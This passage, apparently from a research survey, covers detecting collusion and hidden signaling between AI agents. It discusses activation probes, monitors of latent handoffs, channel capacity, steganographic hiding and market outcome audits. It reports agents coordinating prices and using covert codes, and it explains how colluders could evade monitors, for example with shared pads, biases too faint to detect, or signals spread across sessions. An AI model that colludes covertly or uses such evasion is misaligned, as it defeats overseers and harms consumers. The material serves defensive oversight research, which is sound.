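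A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not separate colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance. Mohsin and Rahman then trained two more probes. The first was a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers and other look-alikes. The second, a "decision probe", was trained on agents that all received the same prompt, which let them choose whether to join the scheme. Some joined and others refused, so the probe could not use differences in the prompt to tell them apart.

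| Test | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners against refusers with the same prompt (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

For the second row, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the recorded context and ran the agents' public replies through the model again. The stronger probe lost most of its ability to separate the groups. It also flagged 59% of runs in which colluders had the instruction but never acted on it, and 90% of runs in which they did. Its flags therefore depend partly on what the agents decide, but more on what they were asked to do.

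The score dropped less in other settings, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. Removing the instruction gives a probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could by itself lower the score. But the decision probe received the same unfamiliar inputs and still reached 0.73, so removing the instruction doesn't destroy all the evidence.

That 0.73 is weaker evidence of a hidden decision than it may seem. Once the private text is removed, colluders and refusers have the same weights and the same kind of context, and differ only in their own replies. Any remaining difference in the activations must come from those replies, which a good enough reader of the transcript could in principle use too.

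The decision probe is also not yet practical as an alarm. Its first version caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 45% in the table comes from a later, exploratory version trained on more kinds of honest agents and tested with the instruction in place. Honest agents who agreed on something in private caused its worst false alarms. Adding more examples of joiners did not help.

A simple baseline can score well if the comparison group is poorly chosen. Mohsin and Rahman used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size to separate colluders from ordinary honest agents, with an AUROC of 0.88. The same baseline scored 0.54 when separating colluders from refusers.

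Another kind of detector has the same weakness. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which needs no examples of misbehavior to learn what normal activity looks like. It scales normal activations to length 1 and averages them into a prototype μ. An agent with activations h then gets the score

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

and AcMAS flags it if δ is too high. On agents compromised by planted prompts, manipulated tools or false memories, its precision and recall were both between 92% and 96%. Mohsin and Rahman had to rebuild the detector because its code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. That is a serious fault in a collusion detector but less so in AcMAS, whose purpose is to find compromised agents. An operator whose agent has received a malicious instruction will want to know even if the agent refused it.

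### A goal with no instruction

Mohsin and Rahman also tested the opposite case, in which agents have a collusive goal but no instruction. They trained a small add-on to the model's weights on colluders' replies, with the instruction deleted, and trained a second add-on in the same way on honest agents' replies. All agents then got the same honest prompt. Agents with the first add-on voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time in a pilot, and agents with the second never did.

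The stronger probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.93. Both also worked on public messages written before any altered agent had openly argued for its option, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.89. This is good evidence that the probes can respond to more than an instruction in the prompt.

The alarm threshold worked poorly in the new setting, however. At the threshold that had previously given 1% false alarms, the stronger probe flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest add-on and 28% of groups with the unaltered model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of groups with the implanted goal. An overseer could recalibrate the stronger probe using honest runs from the new setting, if there were enough of them.

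The probe may have reached its high AUROC by responding to the colluders' style rather than their goal, because the first add-on learned from their replies and may have picked up both. The test covered only ten scenarios. Mohsin and Rahman interpret the stronger probe as mainly detecting an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. They base this interpretation on the combined evidence and did not test it directly.

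Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the activations of agents instructed to collude while the agents were writing. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not lower it. The model therefore seems to use something along the probe's direction when it colludes. Adding the direction to the activations of agents that refused to collude did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text.

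### What the vote and the transcript reveal

If success means that all colluders voted for their option, a detector can identify successful collusion from the votes alone, which is called outcome leakage. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that flagged any vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and caught nothing before it. Language models that judged the transcript scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

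Mohsin and Rahman say that Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote too. The November revision of Rose and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about this. According to one appendix, the committee activations come from the three rounds of discussion, but another appendix refers to the final vote. In either case, keeping only runs in which both colluders voted as instructed leaves out failed attempts at collusion, which an overseer would also want to catch.

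Mohsin and Rahman's remedy is to score every attempt before the vote. They also warn against crediting probes with every case a transcript reader misses, because the transcript may contain very little evidence of collusion. In 57% of their attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote. Their classifier, which knew which option every agent had supported in every round, caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The stronger probe caught 86%, largely because the activations reflected private instructions that the transcript did not include.

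They treat the 5% as an upper limit on what public positions can reveal, but the text can reveal more. In the same test, a simple word-count classifier caught 20% of attempts and a language model judge caught 25%. Both could use tone and wording as well as positions. This matters for a code like the one GPT-5.6 Sol used in its incident updates, where every message took the same position and only the phrasing carried information.

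Transcripts from Shi and colleagues' setting vary widely in how openly the agents discuss collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes that Shi and colleagues released, while a classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. In the runs that Rose and colleagues generated from the same setup, the agents almost never discussed it openly.

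### When the message is itself an activation

Agents can also communicate by passing activations to each other instead of words. In a latent handoff, the sender's activations at its last token become an extra item in the receiver's input. Engineers want this because it is faster and uses fewer tokens than writing a message. The overseer then has a transcript of the agents' actions but not of their communication.

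In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for such channels and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders conspired to keep bids low. The monitor records each handoff with the bid that followed and gives the handoff three scores.

The first measures how unusual the handoff is. For each of its m numbers xⱼ, the monitor knows the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ in ordinary communication, and calculates

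S₁ = (1/m) Σ [(xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ]²

A typical handoff scores about 1. An unusual one need not be harmful, since an agent may simply have something new to report.

The second score measures the effect on the receiver. It compares p, the receiver's bid probabilities after the handoff, with q, its probabilities in a matched case where the monitor blocked the handoff or where the channel carried ordinary content:

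S₂ = max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 D(p ‖ q)

Suppose the receiver can bid 10, 20 or 30 credits. With the handoff blocked, it chooses these bids with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 23. With the handoff delivered, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average is 15. The first term is 8 and the second, using natural logarithms, is about 2.5, so S₂ is about 10.5. This tests for positive listening, with a list of numbers as the signal instead of a sentence.

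For the third score, a network called a sparse autoencoder represents each handoff using at most 16 features from a list it learned from ordinary communication. The score rises if the representation fits poorly or uses features that are rare or new. Kaur and colleagues intend this score mainly to help people interpret an alarm.

The monitor checks the scores in order and counts each one only if all the earlier ones have passed their thresholds. Its average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families. Mixed pairs need an adapter to convert one model's activations into a form the other can use, and Kaur and colleagues fitted the adapters using only ordinary communication.

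These figures include cases in which the bidders colluded in public text and the private channel carried only ordinary content, so they do not measure the detection of latent signals alone. Kaur and colleagues also computed the code in advance to make low bids more likely, so it was not emergent. They told the receiver that a private message was coming and that it should infer the strategic intent.

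A separate test with 25 to 100 bidders counted only latent collusion as a positive case. S₂ alone had an AUROC of 1.00 in every setting, while S₁ ranged from 0.50 to 0.67, so detection depended almost entirely on comparing the receiver's behavior with and without the handoff. This requires a matched control for every suspect handoff, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but means rerunning the receiver in a live market. Some of the settings were also very small, with only eight examples in the smallest.

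### What a probe for an emergent channel would need

To train a probe for emergent signaling, an overseer would need labeled examples from agents that learned to signal without instructions. Work on lying in single models suggests that instructed examples are a poor substitute. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector ranked prompted lies above truthful answers to the same question 90% to 100% of the time, but did so for unprompted lies only 53% to 72% of the time. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous deception recognized instructed deception almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed deception were worse at recognizing spontaneous deception. If signaling follows the same pattern, examples from emergent channels would be much more useful for training probes than examples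 from codes supplied to the agents.

Such examples are hard to label because the prompt alone doesn't determine the label. *Telling FIBS* (2026) addresses this for deception by first asking a model the same question ten times and keeping the question only if all ten answers agree. It then adds a misleading hint to pressure the model to change its answer. Repeating the hinted question up to 16 times can produce both honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt, and each is labeled by comparing it with the model's answer without pressure.

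For signaling, an overseer could obtain labels by letting many pairs of agents work under the same instructions, then swapping their messages to find out which pairs had formed a channel. Dineen and colleagues' early free-writing experiment had this form, but only 2 of its 20 Sol pairs passed this test, far too few to train on. Pairs with a channel also have records full of correct guesses, so a probe could learn to recognize successful pairs instead of signaling, much as a detector that sees the votes can recognize successful collusion. The comparison group would therefore have to include pairs that succeed for some permitted reason.

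The overseer also needs access to the activations. A company that runs all the agents on downloadable models has this access, and Xu and colleagues found that reading the activations adds only about 0.2% to the model's response time. For a closed model such as Sol, only the provider can read them. *AgentDecept* partly avoids this problem by replaying one model's recorded actions through a second model and probing the second. But the second model's activations can only reflect what is in the record, so the probe would miss a private instruction or shared history that the overseer does not have.

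A signaling channel has a sender and a receiver, and a probe on one leaves the other unexamined. If two rival sellers use closed models from different providers, neither provider can probe both agents. A competition authority would need both providers to cooperate.

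## How much a channel can carry, and how little can be detected

An overseer who cannot probe one or both agents may still be able to limit what passes between them. It then helps to know the maximum information their behavior could carry under any code, and how much they could pass without leaving a detectable trace.

### Capacity

Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which information can reliably pass through a channel. If the sender does X and the receiver observes Y,

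C = max I(X; Y)

where the maximum covers every way the sender could distribute its choices. Mutual information measures what a sender reveals with its present habits, while capacity measures what it could reveal with the best possible ones. An overseer can calculate a capacity without knowing the code, or even whether one exists.

The last two digits of a price have 100 possible values. If the receiver sees them exactly, they can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per price. A marketplace can remove this capacity by rounding every price to a whole dollar, though the dollar amounts can still carry a signal.

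Collusion may require very little communication. Four firms that rig a series of auctions need only log₂ 4 = 2 bits to name the next winner, and only if the choice depends on something the others don't know, such as which firm has idle trucks this week. If the firms take turns in a fixed order, they can agree once on one of the 24 possible orders, which takes about 4.6 bits, and never need to signal again.

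Noise lowers a channel's capacity but rarely reduces it to zero. If a sender signals yes or no once per round and chance flips 11% of the signals, the capacity is 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit per round, where H(0.11) is the entropy of an 11/89 split. If the sender repeats each answer three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate drops from 11% to about 3.4%. Repetition is inefficient, since each further drop in errors takes more repeats. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that better codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes while still delivering almost half a bit per round.

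### Informing a partner through one's own moves

The formula for capacity assumes that the sender can use any distribution of choices, but a seller or a card player can't do that without giving something up. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) makes the point that agents who communicate through their actions cannot choose the best distribution of signals separately from the purpose of those actions. What the receiver observes may also depend on the state of the world and on the receiver's own behavior.

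*Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) analyzes repeated games in which one player knows more than the other about a changing state and can share this knowledge during play, though sharing may lower the players' payoffs or be limited in amount. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) explains an example that the same three researchers had solved in 2003. Alice knows the results of a long series of coin flips in advance, but Bob doesn't. In each round, they guess the next flip at the same time and score a point only if both are right. Then they see the flip and each other's guess. They can agree on a strategy before Alice learns the results, but after that they can communicate only through their guesses.

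If Alice always guesses correctly, Bob learns nothing about later flips and the players score in half the rounds. They can do better by grouping the rounds in pairs. In the first round of each pair, Alice guesses the result of the second flip instead of the first. Both players are right a quarter of the time in the first round and always right in the second, for an average score of 0.625 per round.

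The best possible average is about 0.81. (Cuff and Zhao print 0.82, but their formula gives 0.81.) To reach this average, Alice guesses wrong on purpose in about 13% of rounds, and the pattern of her guesses gives Bob about 0.45 bits of information per round on future flips.

Cuff and Zhao derived a general condition for games of this kind, where the states are independent of each other and the receiver sees only the sender's past actions. With X for the state, A for the sender's action and B for the receiver's, the pair can achieve a pattern of play if

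H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

and cannot achieve it if the left side is smaller. The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the sender's action for someone who knows the state and the receiver's action. This is the room the sender has for signals. The right side is how strongly the receiver's behavior depends on the state. If the state completely determines Alice's guess, the left side is zero and Bob cannot beat chance. A sender that always makes the single best move for the current state therefore can't tell its partner anything about later ones. It needs either ties between equally good moves, like those Sokota and colleagues exploited, or deliberate mistakes.

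The best score stays the same even if Bob sees only Alice's guesses, not the flips or the score. A receiver that already has a code therefore does not need feedback, but the GPT-5.6 Sol pairs, which had to develop their own, stopped improving when the feedback ended.

Alice's mistakes are also evidence if the overseer knows that she has seen the results, because the overseer will wonder why she keeps getting some of them wrong. An overseer who doesn't know this sees that she is right 87% of the time and may attribute that to skill.

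### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers studied leftover capacity long before learning agents were a concern. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. An operating system can stop the program from sending messages or writing files that the owner can read. But the owner has to see the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

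The program could also vary its load on the computer, which another program could detect as changes in the machine's speed. This channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the data through reliably however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero.

He called such a route a covert channel, one that nobody intended for passing information. The term describes a channel's purpose, not how well it is hidden, so a covert channel may be easy for an overseer to see. He classed the bill separately, as a legitimate channel. A price is like the bill, because a seller has to post it and rivals can read it.

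Lampson considered it impractical to solve the problem by cutting the program off from all others. He proposed masking instead, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into these channels. With a published list of charges, for example, the customer can calculate the bill without the program's help. A customer who finds that enforcement takes too many resources can limit the channels' capacity and accept some leakage.

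The US Department of Defense put numbers on such limits in the 1980s. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its criteria for evaluating secure computers (the "Orange Book"), treats anything above 100 bits per second as a high rate, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most applications, since closing them often slows the system for everyone. Where possible, a system should still be able to audit the use of any channel that could exceed 0.1 bits per second.

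At 1 bit per second, a program could leak 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes, so stealing a database would be slow. But four firms colluding on one auction a day need only 2 bits a day to choose who gets the contract, which is 43,200 times less. The thresholds make sense for secrets whose value grows with their length, but they offer little protection against collusion.

### What an ideal receiver could learn

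Capacity covers every code that a sender might use. For a particular sender, the overseer may want to know how much its messages give away now. Dineen and colleagues use a measure called one-guess vulnerability, which is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits exactly and makes one guess per message. For K equally likely secrets,

V = (1/K) Σ max q(m | s)

where q(m | s) is the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s. The maximum is over the secrets and the sum is over the messages. In other words, the ideal receiver responds to each message with the secret that makes it most likely.

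Suppose a sender has four equally likely secrets and always writes sentence A for the first, B for the second and C for both the third and the fourth. Its one-guess vulnerability is (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 75%. A partner that has so far learned only what A means, and guesses at random among the other three secrets when it sees B or C, is right 50% of the time. The messages already contain enough information for the partner to raise its accuracy to 75% as soon as it learns the code, and it can then decode any old messages it has kept.

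No receiver can be more accurate than V on a single message. A low V is therefore more reassuring than a partner's poor performance, which another receiver might improve on.

The measure is easy to calculate for four fixed sentences but hard to calculate for free text. If every message is worded differently, each one appears with only one secret, and a simple count gives a vulnerability of 100% even for an innocent sender. The overseer has to train a decoder on some messages and test it on others instead. The result is only a lower limit on V, because a better decoder may exist.

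V also covers only one message at a time. The seller in the first section's example, which raised its price 60% of the time when demand was high and 40% when it was low, revealed 0.03 bits per price and had a one-guess vulnerability of 60%. But if demand stays the same for 100 prices and chance affects each price separately, a rival that counts the rises will identify the level of demand about 98% of the time.

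### How fast evidence builds up

The overseer can add up weak evidence in the same way. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two explanations for what a sender does. Under one, its behavior follows the innocent distribution P. Under the other, it follows Q, the distribution that results from hiding messages. The Kullback-Leibler distance between them, e = D(P ‖ Q), measures the evidence available per round. If the overseer allows no false alarms and the rounds are independent, the probability of missing the hidden messages after n rounds is at least

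2^(−ne)

When e is 0.01 bits, this is 1/2 after 100 rounds and about 1/1,000 after 1,000 rounds.

These are lower limits, and an actual detector can do much worse. An honest seller might raise its price in 50% of rounds and a signaling seller in 56%, which makes e about 0.01 bits. An honest seller could produce any sequence of rises by chance, so an overseer who allows no false alarms can never accuse anyone. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the best test counts the rises and misses about 87% of signaling sellers after 100 rounds and about 7% after 1,000. If the signaling seller halves its bias by raising its price in 53% of rounds, e falls to a quarter of its value and the overseer needs about four times as many rounds.

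All of this assumes that the overseer knows how an honest seller behaves. If a change of season can move the honest rate from 50% to 56%, the overseer can't tell the two sellers apart even with an endless log. Cachin notes that the usefulness of his model likewise depends on how accurately it describes innocent messages.

### Hiding without a trace

If P and Q are identical, e is zero and the hiding is perfectly secure. Any detector will then flag guilty and innocent senders at the same rate, however long the log is.

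Cachin's simplest example uses a one-time pad, a list of random bits that the sender and receiver share in advance. The pad is as long as the message, is never reused, and works like the shared coin flips in Chen and Gündüz's scheme. If innocent senders also produce random bits, an observer can't detect the message from the output.

Motwani and colleagues listed what two language models would need to hide messages with perfect security. The models must share the pad, the encoding and decoding methods, and the same sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They must also be able to do several things, such as compute the probability of each possible next word and store the pad. If the overseer has limited computing power, a shared generator of random-looking numbers can replace the pad.

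Agents that develop a code as they go start without this shared material, so their codes are more likely to leave some trace, though it may be too faint to find in a short log. Codes are harder to detect when the agents' operators or earlier sessions gave them a common secret.

Cachin also remarks that no prison warden would let inmates exchange one-time-pad messages. Perfect security depends on what counts as innocent, which the overseer can often influence. For example, a market operator could refuse prices whose last digits look random, so sellers would have no innocent random digits to imitate.

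If the overseer cannot change the innocent distribution and e is zero, it cannot detect hidden content by reading the messages. Anwar and colleagues note that hidden content is useful only if it affects what the receiver does, so testing the receiver's behavior can still work.

### The detection frontier

Senders can usually lower e by sending less. The rate below which outside detectors do no meaningfully better than chance is what Ghanem calls the detection frontier, and he has not yet measured where it lies. His argument for it rests on a standard inequality. At a false-alarm rate α, recall can be at most

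α + √(ε / 2)

where ε is the same distance as e, in nats instead of bits. A distance of 0.005 nats allows a gain of at most 5 percentage points over flagging cases at random.

That limit applies to all the evidence the detector judges together, so the frontier depends on the length of the log. If every round independently adds 0.005 nats, 1,000 rounds add 5 nats, and the formula gives a value above 1, which rules nothing out. A sender that keeps the same small bias will eventually cross the frontier, and only one with e equal to zero can stay below it forever. Colluders can delay this by spreading a message over several sessions if the detector starts over each time. Ghanem suggests linking each agent's sessions so that the evidence keeps accumulating.

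### Limits as a safeguard

Since some signals will escape detection, an overseer can try to reduce how much information the agents can send. This requires knowing which channels exist, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. If agents can signal separately through prices, timing and wording, the total capacity is the sum of the three, and closing one channel leaves the others open.

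Rounding does little harm when the digits it removes serve no purpose. The FCC lost almost nothing by making bidders choose from preset amounts. But petrol stations compete over cents per liter, so rounding their prices to whole dollars would eliminate that competition. Coarse prices also leave plenty of capacity for collusion. A choice among the 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' simulations could carry up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, nearly twice the 2 bits needed to name a winner among four firms.

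Adding noise slows a channel without closing it, as Lampson objected. The overseer would have to flip a yes-or-no signal 45% of the time to cut it to 0.007 bits per round, or about one bit in 140 rounds. That is the same as replacing nine decisions in ten with a coin toss, which would ruin most businesses. Noise works better on details that nobody needs. Some older operating systems numbered new processes in sequence, so a program could tell from a gap in the numbers that another program had started one. Assigning the numbers at random removes most of this channel with almost no downside.

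An overseer who adds noise should keep the original record. Cachin relies on the standard result that processing data never increases the distance between two distributions. Noise that obscures the signal for the receiver may therefore also obscure the evidence for anyone else who sees only the noisy version.

Limiting the number of rounds caps the total information agents can send and gives them less time to develop a code. Sol pairs choosing among four sentences were right only 54% of the time after eight rounds, so changing partners often could keep such pairs from getting much further. The limit does little against agents that already share a convention, such as the order that separate copies of Sol chose for the weather sentences. It also gives the overseer a shorter log and deprives the agents of the ordinary benefits of long collaboration.

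Erasing memory is also an old idea. Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Erasing everything usually stops a receiver from reading a learned code, but partial erasure was much less effective in the security games that Dineen and colleagues ran with Sol and Terra as senders. Receivers were as accurate with the last 16 rounds as with all 60, and nearly as accurate with the last eight. An overseer would have to leave fewer than eight, and an agent that remembers so few exchanges would be a poor assistant for most long jobs. These tests also shortened the memory only after the agents had learned the code. Agents with a short memory from the start might never learn one, in which case limiting memory would work better than the results suggest. Erasing a model's history would not remove a convention stored in its weights.

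### Three bits per kilobyte

The best-known capacity estimate for text comes from *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). They were concerned that a single model could hide steps of its reasoning in its answer and use them later in the same text, so the sender and the receiver are the same model. They built programs that used language models to answer questions while hiding a random string of bits in the answers. A paraphraser rewrote each answer, a decoder tried to recover the string, and a judge model checked that neither the hiding nor the rewriting had spoiled the answer.

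If the string has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a share f of cases, they estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f)]

For example, recovering a four-bit string half the time gives about 1.05 bits per answer. The formula counts every imperfect recovery as a complete failure, which makes the estimate too low, but two other methods gave similar results.

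Under the right conditions, paraphrasing held all the schemes to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte or less. One condition is that the paraphraser be too weak to read the hidden message, because a paraphraser that can read the message might preserve it. Most of the experiments therefore used GPT-4 to hide the bits and GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the text. Roger and Greenblatt also left out schemes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, because they assumed developers would train the paraphraser after the hiding model was finished.

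At 3 bits per kilobyte, about 170 words of English could single out one of eight firms, and our four bidders could name a winner in about 110 words. In another experiment, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 stock introductions, depending on the election year in a puzzle about the user's politics. The choice carries at most 4.2 bits, but it helped the model match the user's political views more often than a model that answered directly. Random introductions gave no such help. The model failed to learn this scheme in two of six training runs.

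The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte describes schemes that Roger and Greenblatt built in 2023, and later schemes have done better. Mathew and colleagues optimized schemes against paraphrasing and produced some that survived it. The three Sol pairs that learned with a paraphraser in place from the start reached accuracies of 75% to 87.5%. If their wrong guesses were evenly spread, this is about 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update, or roughly 7 to 10 bits per kilobyte for updates of 120 characters. These pairs did not meet Roger and Greenblatt's conditions, because the paraphraser was another copy of Sol and often changed the facts. A weaker and more faithful paraphraser might have lowered their rates.

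Motwani and colleagues point out that paraphrasing often makes agents worse at their task. Loose paraphrasing can also break code or change the meaning of quoted contract terms.

None of these limits is likely to reduce a working channel below the 2 bits that a bidding ring needs without burdening honest users more than they would accept. Rounding may help more by making signals expensive. If bids were restricted to preset amounts, a bidder like US West would have to encode its message in significant sums of money instead of spare digits. Like Alice, it would then leave a record of costly choices that the task alone does not explain.

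## From a detected channel to a finding of collusion

A signaling channel exists when one agent's behavior carries private information and another agent acts on it. To call this collusion, an overseer must also show that the agents are coordinating, for their own benefit or toward a shared goal, against the interests or rules of the people they answer to or trade with. Channels and collusion can each occur without the other.

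| | Collusion | No collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Signaling channel** | Two sellers coordinate their asking prices through the first letter of a message | Two teammates use a private line to avoid doing the same task twice |
| **No signaling channel** | Two Q-learning sellers keep prices high by punishing each other's cuts | Two sellers raise their prices after reading about the same failed harvest |

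The sellers with the first-letter code are from Denamganaï's simulated markets. The teammates are from Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues' *Colosseum* (2026), which tests teams of language models on shared work. In one exchange, an agent privately told its partner which task it would take and suggested they avoid duplicates. The team's operator wanted the work divided sensibly, so the private message served the operator as well.

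The Q-learning sellers come from simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which prices revealed no private information. Critics argue that those prices stayed high because the sellers had not explored enough alternatives. If so, these sellers were not colluding either.

Analyzing the signals can't settle whether a channel is collusive. Two bidding agents that share information on behalf of one company are doing their job, while the same exchange between agents of rival companies could be bid rigging.

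### Plain words, private channels and shared incentives

Denamganaï distinguishes three forms of collusion, each of which leaves different evidence. Agents can agree in plain words, coordinate through a private channel, or simply follow shared incentives.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example of agents colluding in plain language. In February 2026, the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending business, had proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A monitor that reads messages can catch this, but the overseer still has to check whether the agents did what they proposed. In a similar simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Nakamura and colleagues call plans that agents don't carry out "collusion on paper".

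When agents use a private channel, their words look innocent, so the evidence has to come from how the receiver behaves. Swapping messages and running the partner-outsider test can provide that evidence, but Denamganaï stresses that his test detects a private channel, not collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark includes honest agents that have extra instructions and a private line for a legitimate purpose. If such agents developed a shorthand, the test could flag it.

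Shared incentives are the hardest to detect from behavior. In Denamganaï's markets with a joint bonus and neutral messages, there was nothing for a message monitor or his own test to detect. But the bonus is evidence. An overseer who can read the sellers' instructions will see it, and one who can change them can rerun the market without the bonus to see whether prices fall.

Some borderline cases of this form involve no coordination at all. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which a platform ranks products, sellers write the product descriptions, and AI shopping agents are the customers. The platform and the sellers separately learned to exploit the shopping agents' biases. Together they did more than twice the harm to consumers that independent strategies would have done. Affonso calls this collusion, which stretches the word because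 they did not coordinate, but consumers still lose money.

### Judging the outcome

Some researchers therefore propose to judge results instead of looking for signals. Nakamura and colleagues do this for teams that are supposed to cooperate, such as agents that divide up software tickets or move supplies between hospitals. They define an agent's regret as the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is then

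(average regret outside the suspected coalition) − (average regret inside it)

If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3, an average of 2, and their four teammates average 5, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. On average, the suspects came closer to their best available results than their teammates did.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a secret channel, without hinting that they should collude, and repeated this with 19 models. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19, but chance alone would produce a rise in about half. Averaged over all models, it rose by 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no clear effect on what the agents did. A language model also read the conversations and rated collusion from 0 to 5, and this rating did rise, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini, the coalition advantage rose significantly, but they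 had picked that model because its first result was high.

Collusion may not show up in a team's total performance. In the hospital setting, some coalitions had instructions to help themselves without lowering the team's total reward. Those that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the team's overall regret stayed at its normal level. An auditor can detect this by measuring the coalition advantage, but only if they already know which agents to suspect.

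For markets, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that a regulator can apply to one seller at a time. For each price the seller has used, the auditor takes all the rounds with that price and asks whether another price would have earned more in them. Write pₜ for the seller's price in round t, uₜ(p) for the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ for a rule that replaces each price with another. Over T rounds, the seller's calibrated regret is

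R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Suppose a seller charges $10 in 60% of rounds and $8 in the rest. In the $10 rounds, the best alternative was $9, which would have earned $1 more per round, and no other price would have earned more than $8 did in the remaining rounds. The seller's calibrated regret is then 0.6 × $1 = $0.60 per round, averaged over all rounds.

The calculation leaves the rivals' prices as they were, so it ignores retaliation. Ignoring retaliation is what allows it to expose a cartel that depends on threats. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of punishment passes up a profitable cut in every round, and the audit counts the lost profit as regret.

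A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. If charging $9 would have earned the seller $2 less in each $8 round, always charging $9 would have left it $0.20 per round worse off. It would then pass if no other single price would have earned more than the seller actually earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that a rival can lead some algorithms that meet this weaker standard to charge high prices, so that both sellers profit and pass.

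The auditor also has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 audit requires sellers to try every price occasionally, with known probabilities. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes that prices a seller never tried would have earned as much as the data allow.

Either way, the audit may need a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a number of rounds that is always enough, and this number grows with (k × p̄ / αr)². Here k is the number of price levels, p̄ the highest price, α the minimum probability of trying each price and r the regret that the regulator will tolerate. With ten price levels up to $10, a minimum 1% chance of trying each and a tolerated regret of 10 cents, the squared term is 10 billion. A practical test may need far fewer rounds, because this is a worst-case guarantee.

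### The case for outcome audits, and what they miss

Hartline and colleagues argue that outcome audits are fair because any seller can pass by pricing well, whatever its rivals do. The audits also allow sellers to respond to information they all have. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher during the week, and charging more on those days is not collusion. The auditor does not need to read source code, which reveals little about a neural network, or devise test inputs that a program might detect, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. In their 2025 paper, they call the approach consequentialist because it evaluates what happened in a particular run, not the algorithm itself.

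However, an outcome can't show what caused it. The prices of Lee's GPT sellers drifted so high that the sellers earned less than under competition. They would very likely fail the audit, despite showing little sign of coordination. Hartline and colleagues could reply that a regulator may reasonably forbid such pricing anyway. That is a good argument for a licensing rule, but not for finding that two firms conspired.

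Sometimes the audit does point toward a cause. In the earlier example from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller draws its prices at random and the other learns to charge just under $10. The learner would pass the audit because no other price would have earned it noticeably more. The random seller would fail because it often charged $4 or $5 when it could have made the sale at nearly $10. The audit would therefore identify the seller whose pricing made the high prices possible, even though both profited equally.

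Sellers can also pass the audit by pricing as if their costs were higher than they are. The auditor usually knows only a range of possible costs and passes a seller if any cost in that range would make its prices sensible. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning sellers with high prices had low estimated regret once the range extended far above their true cost. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market concerned.

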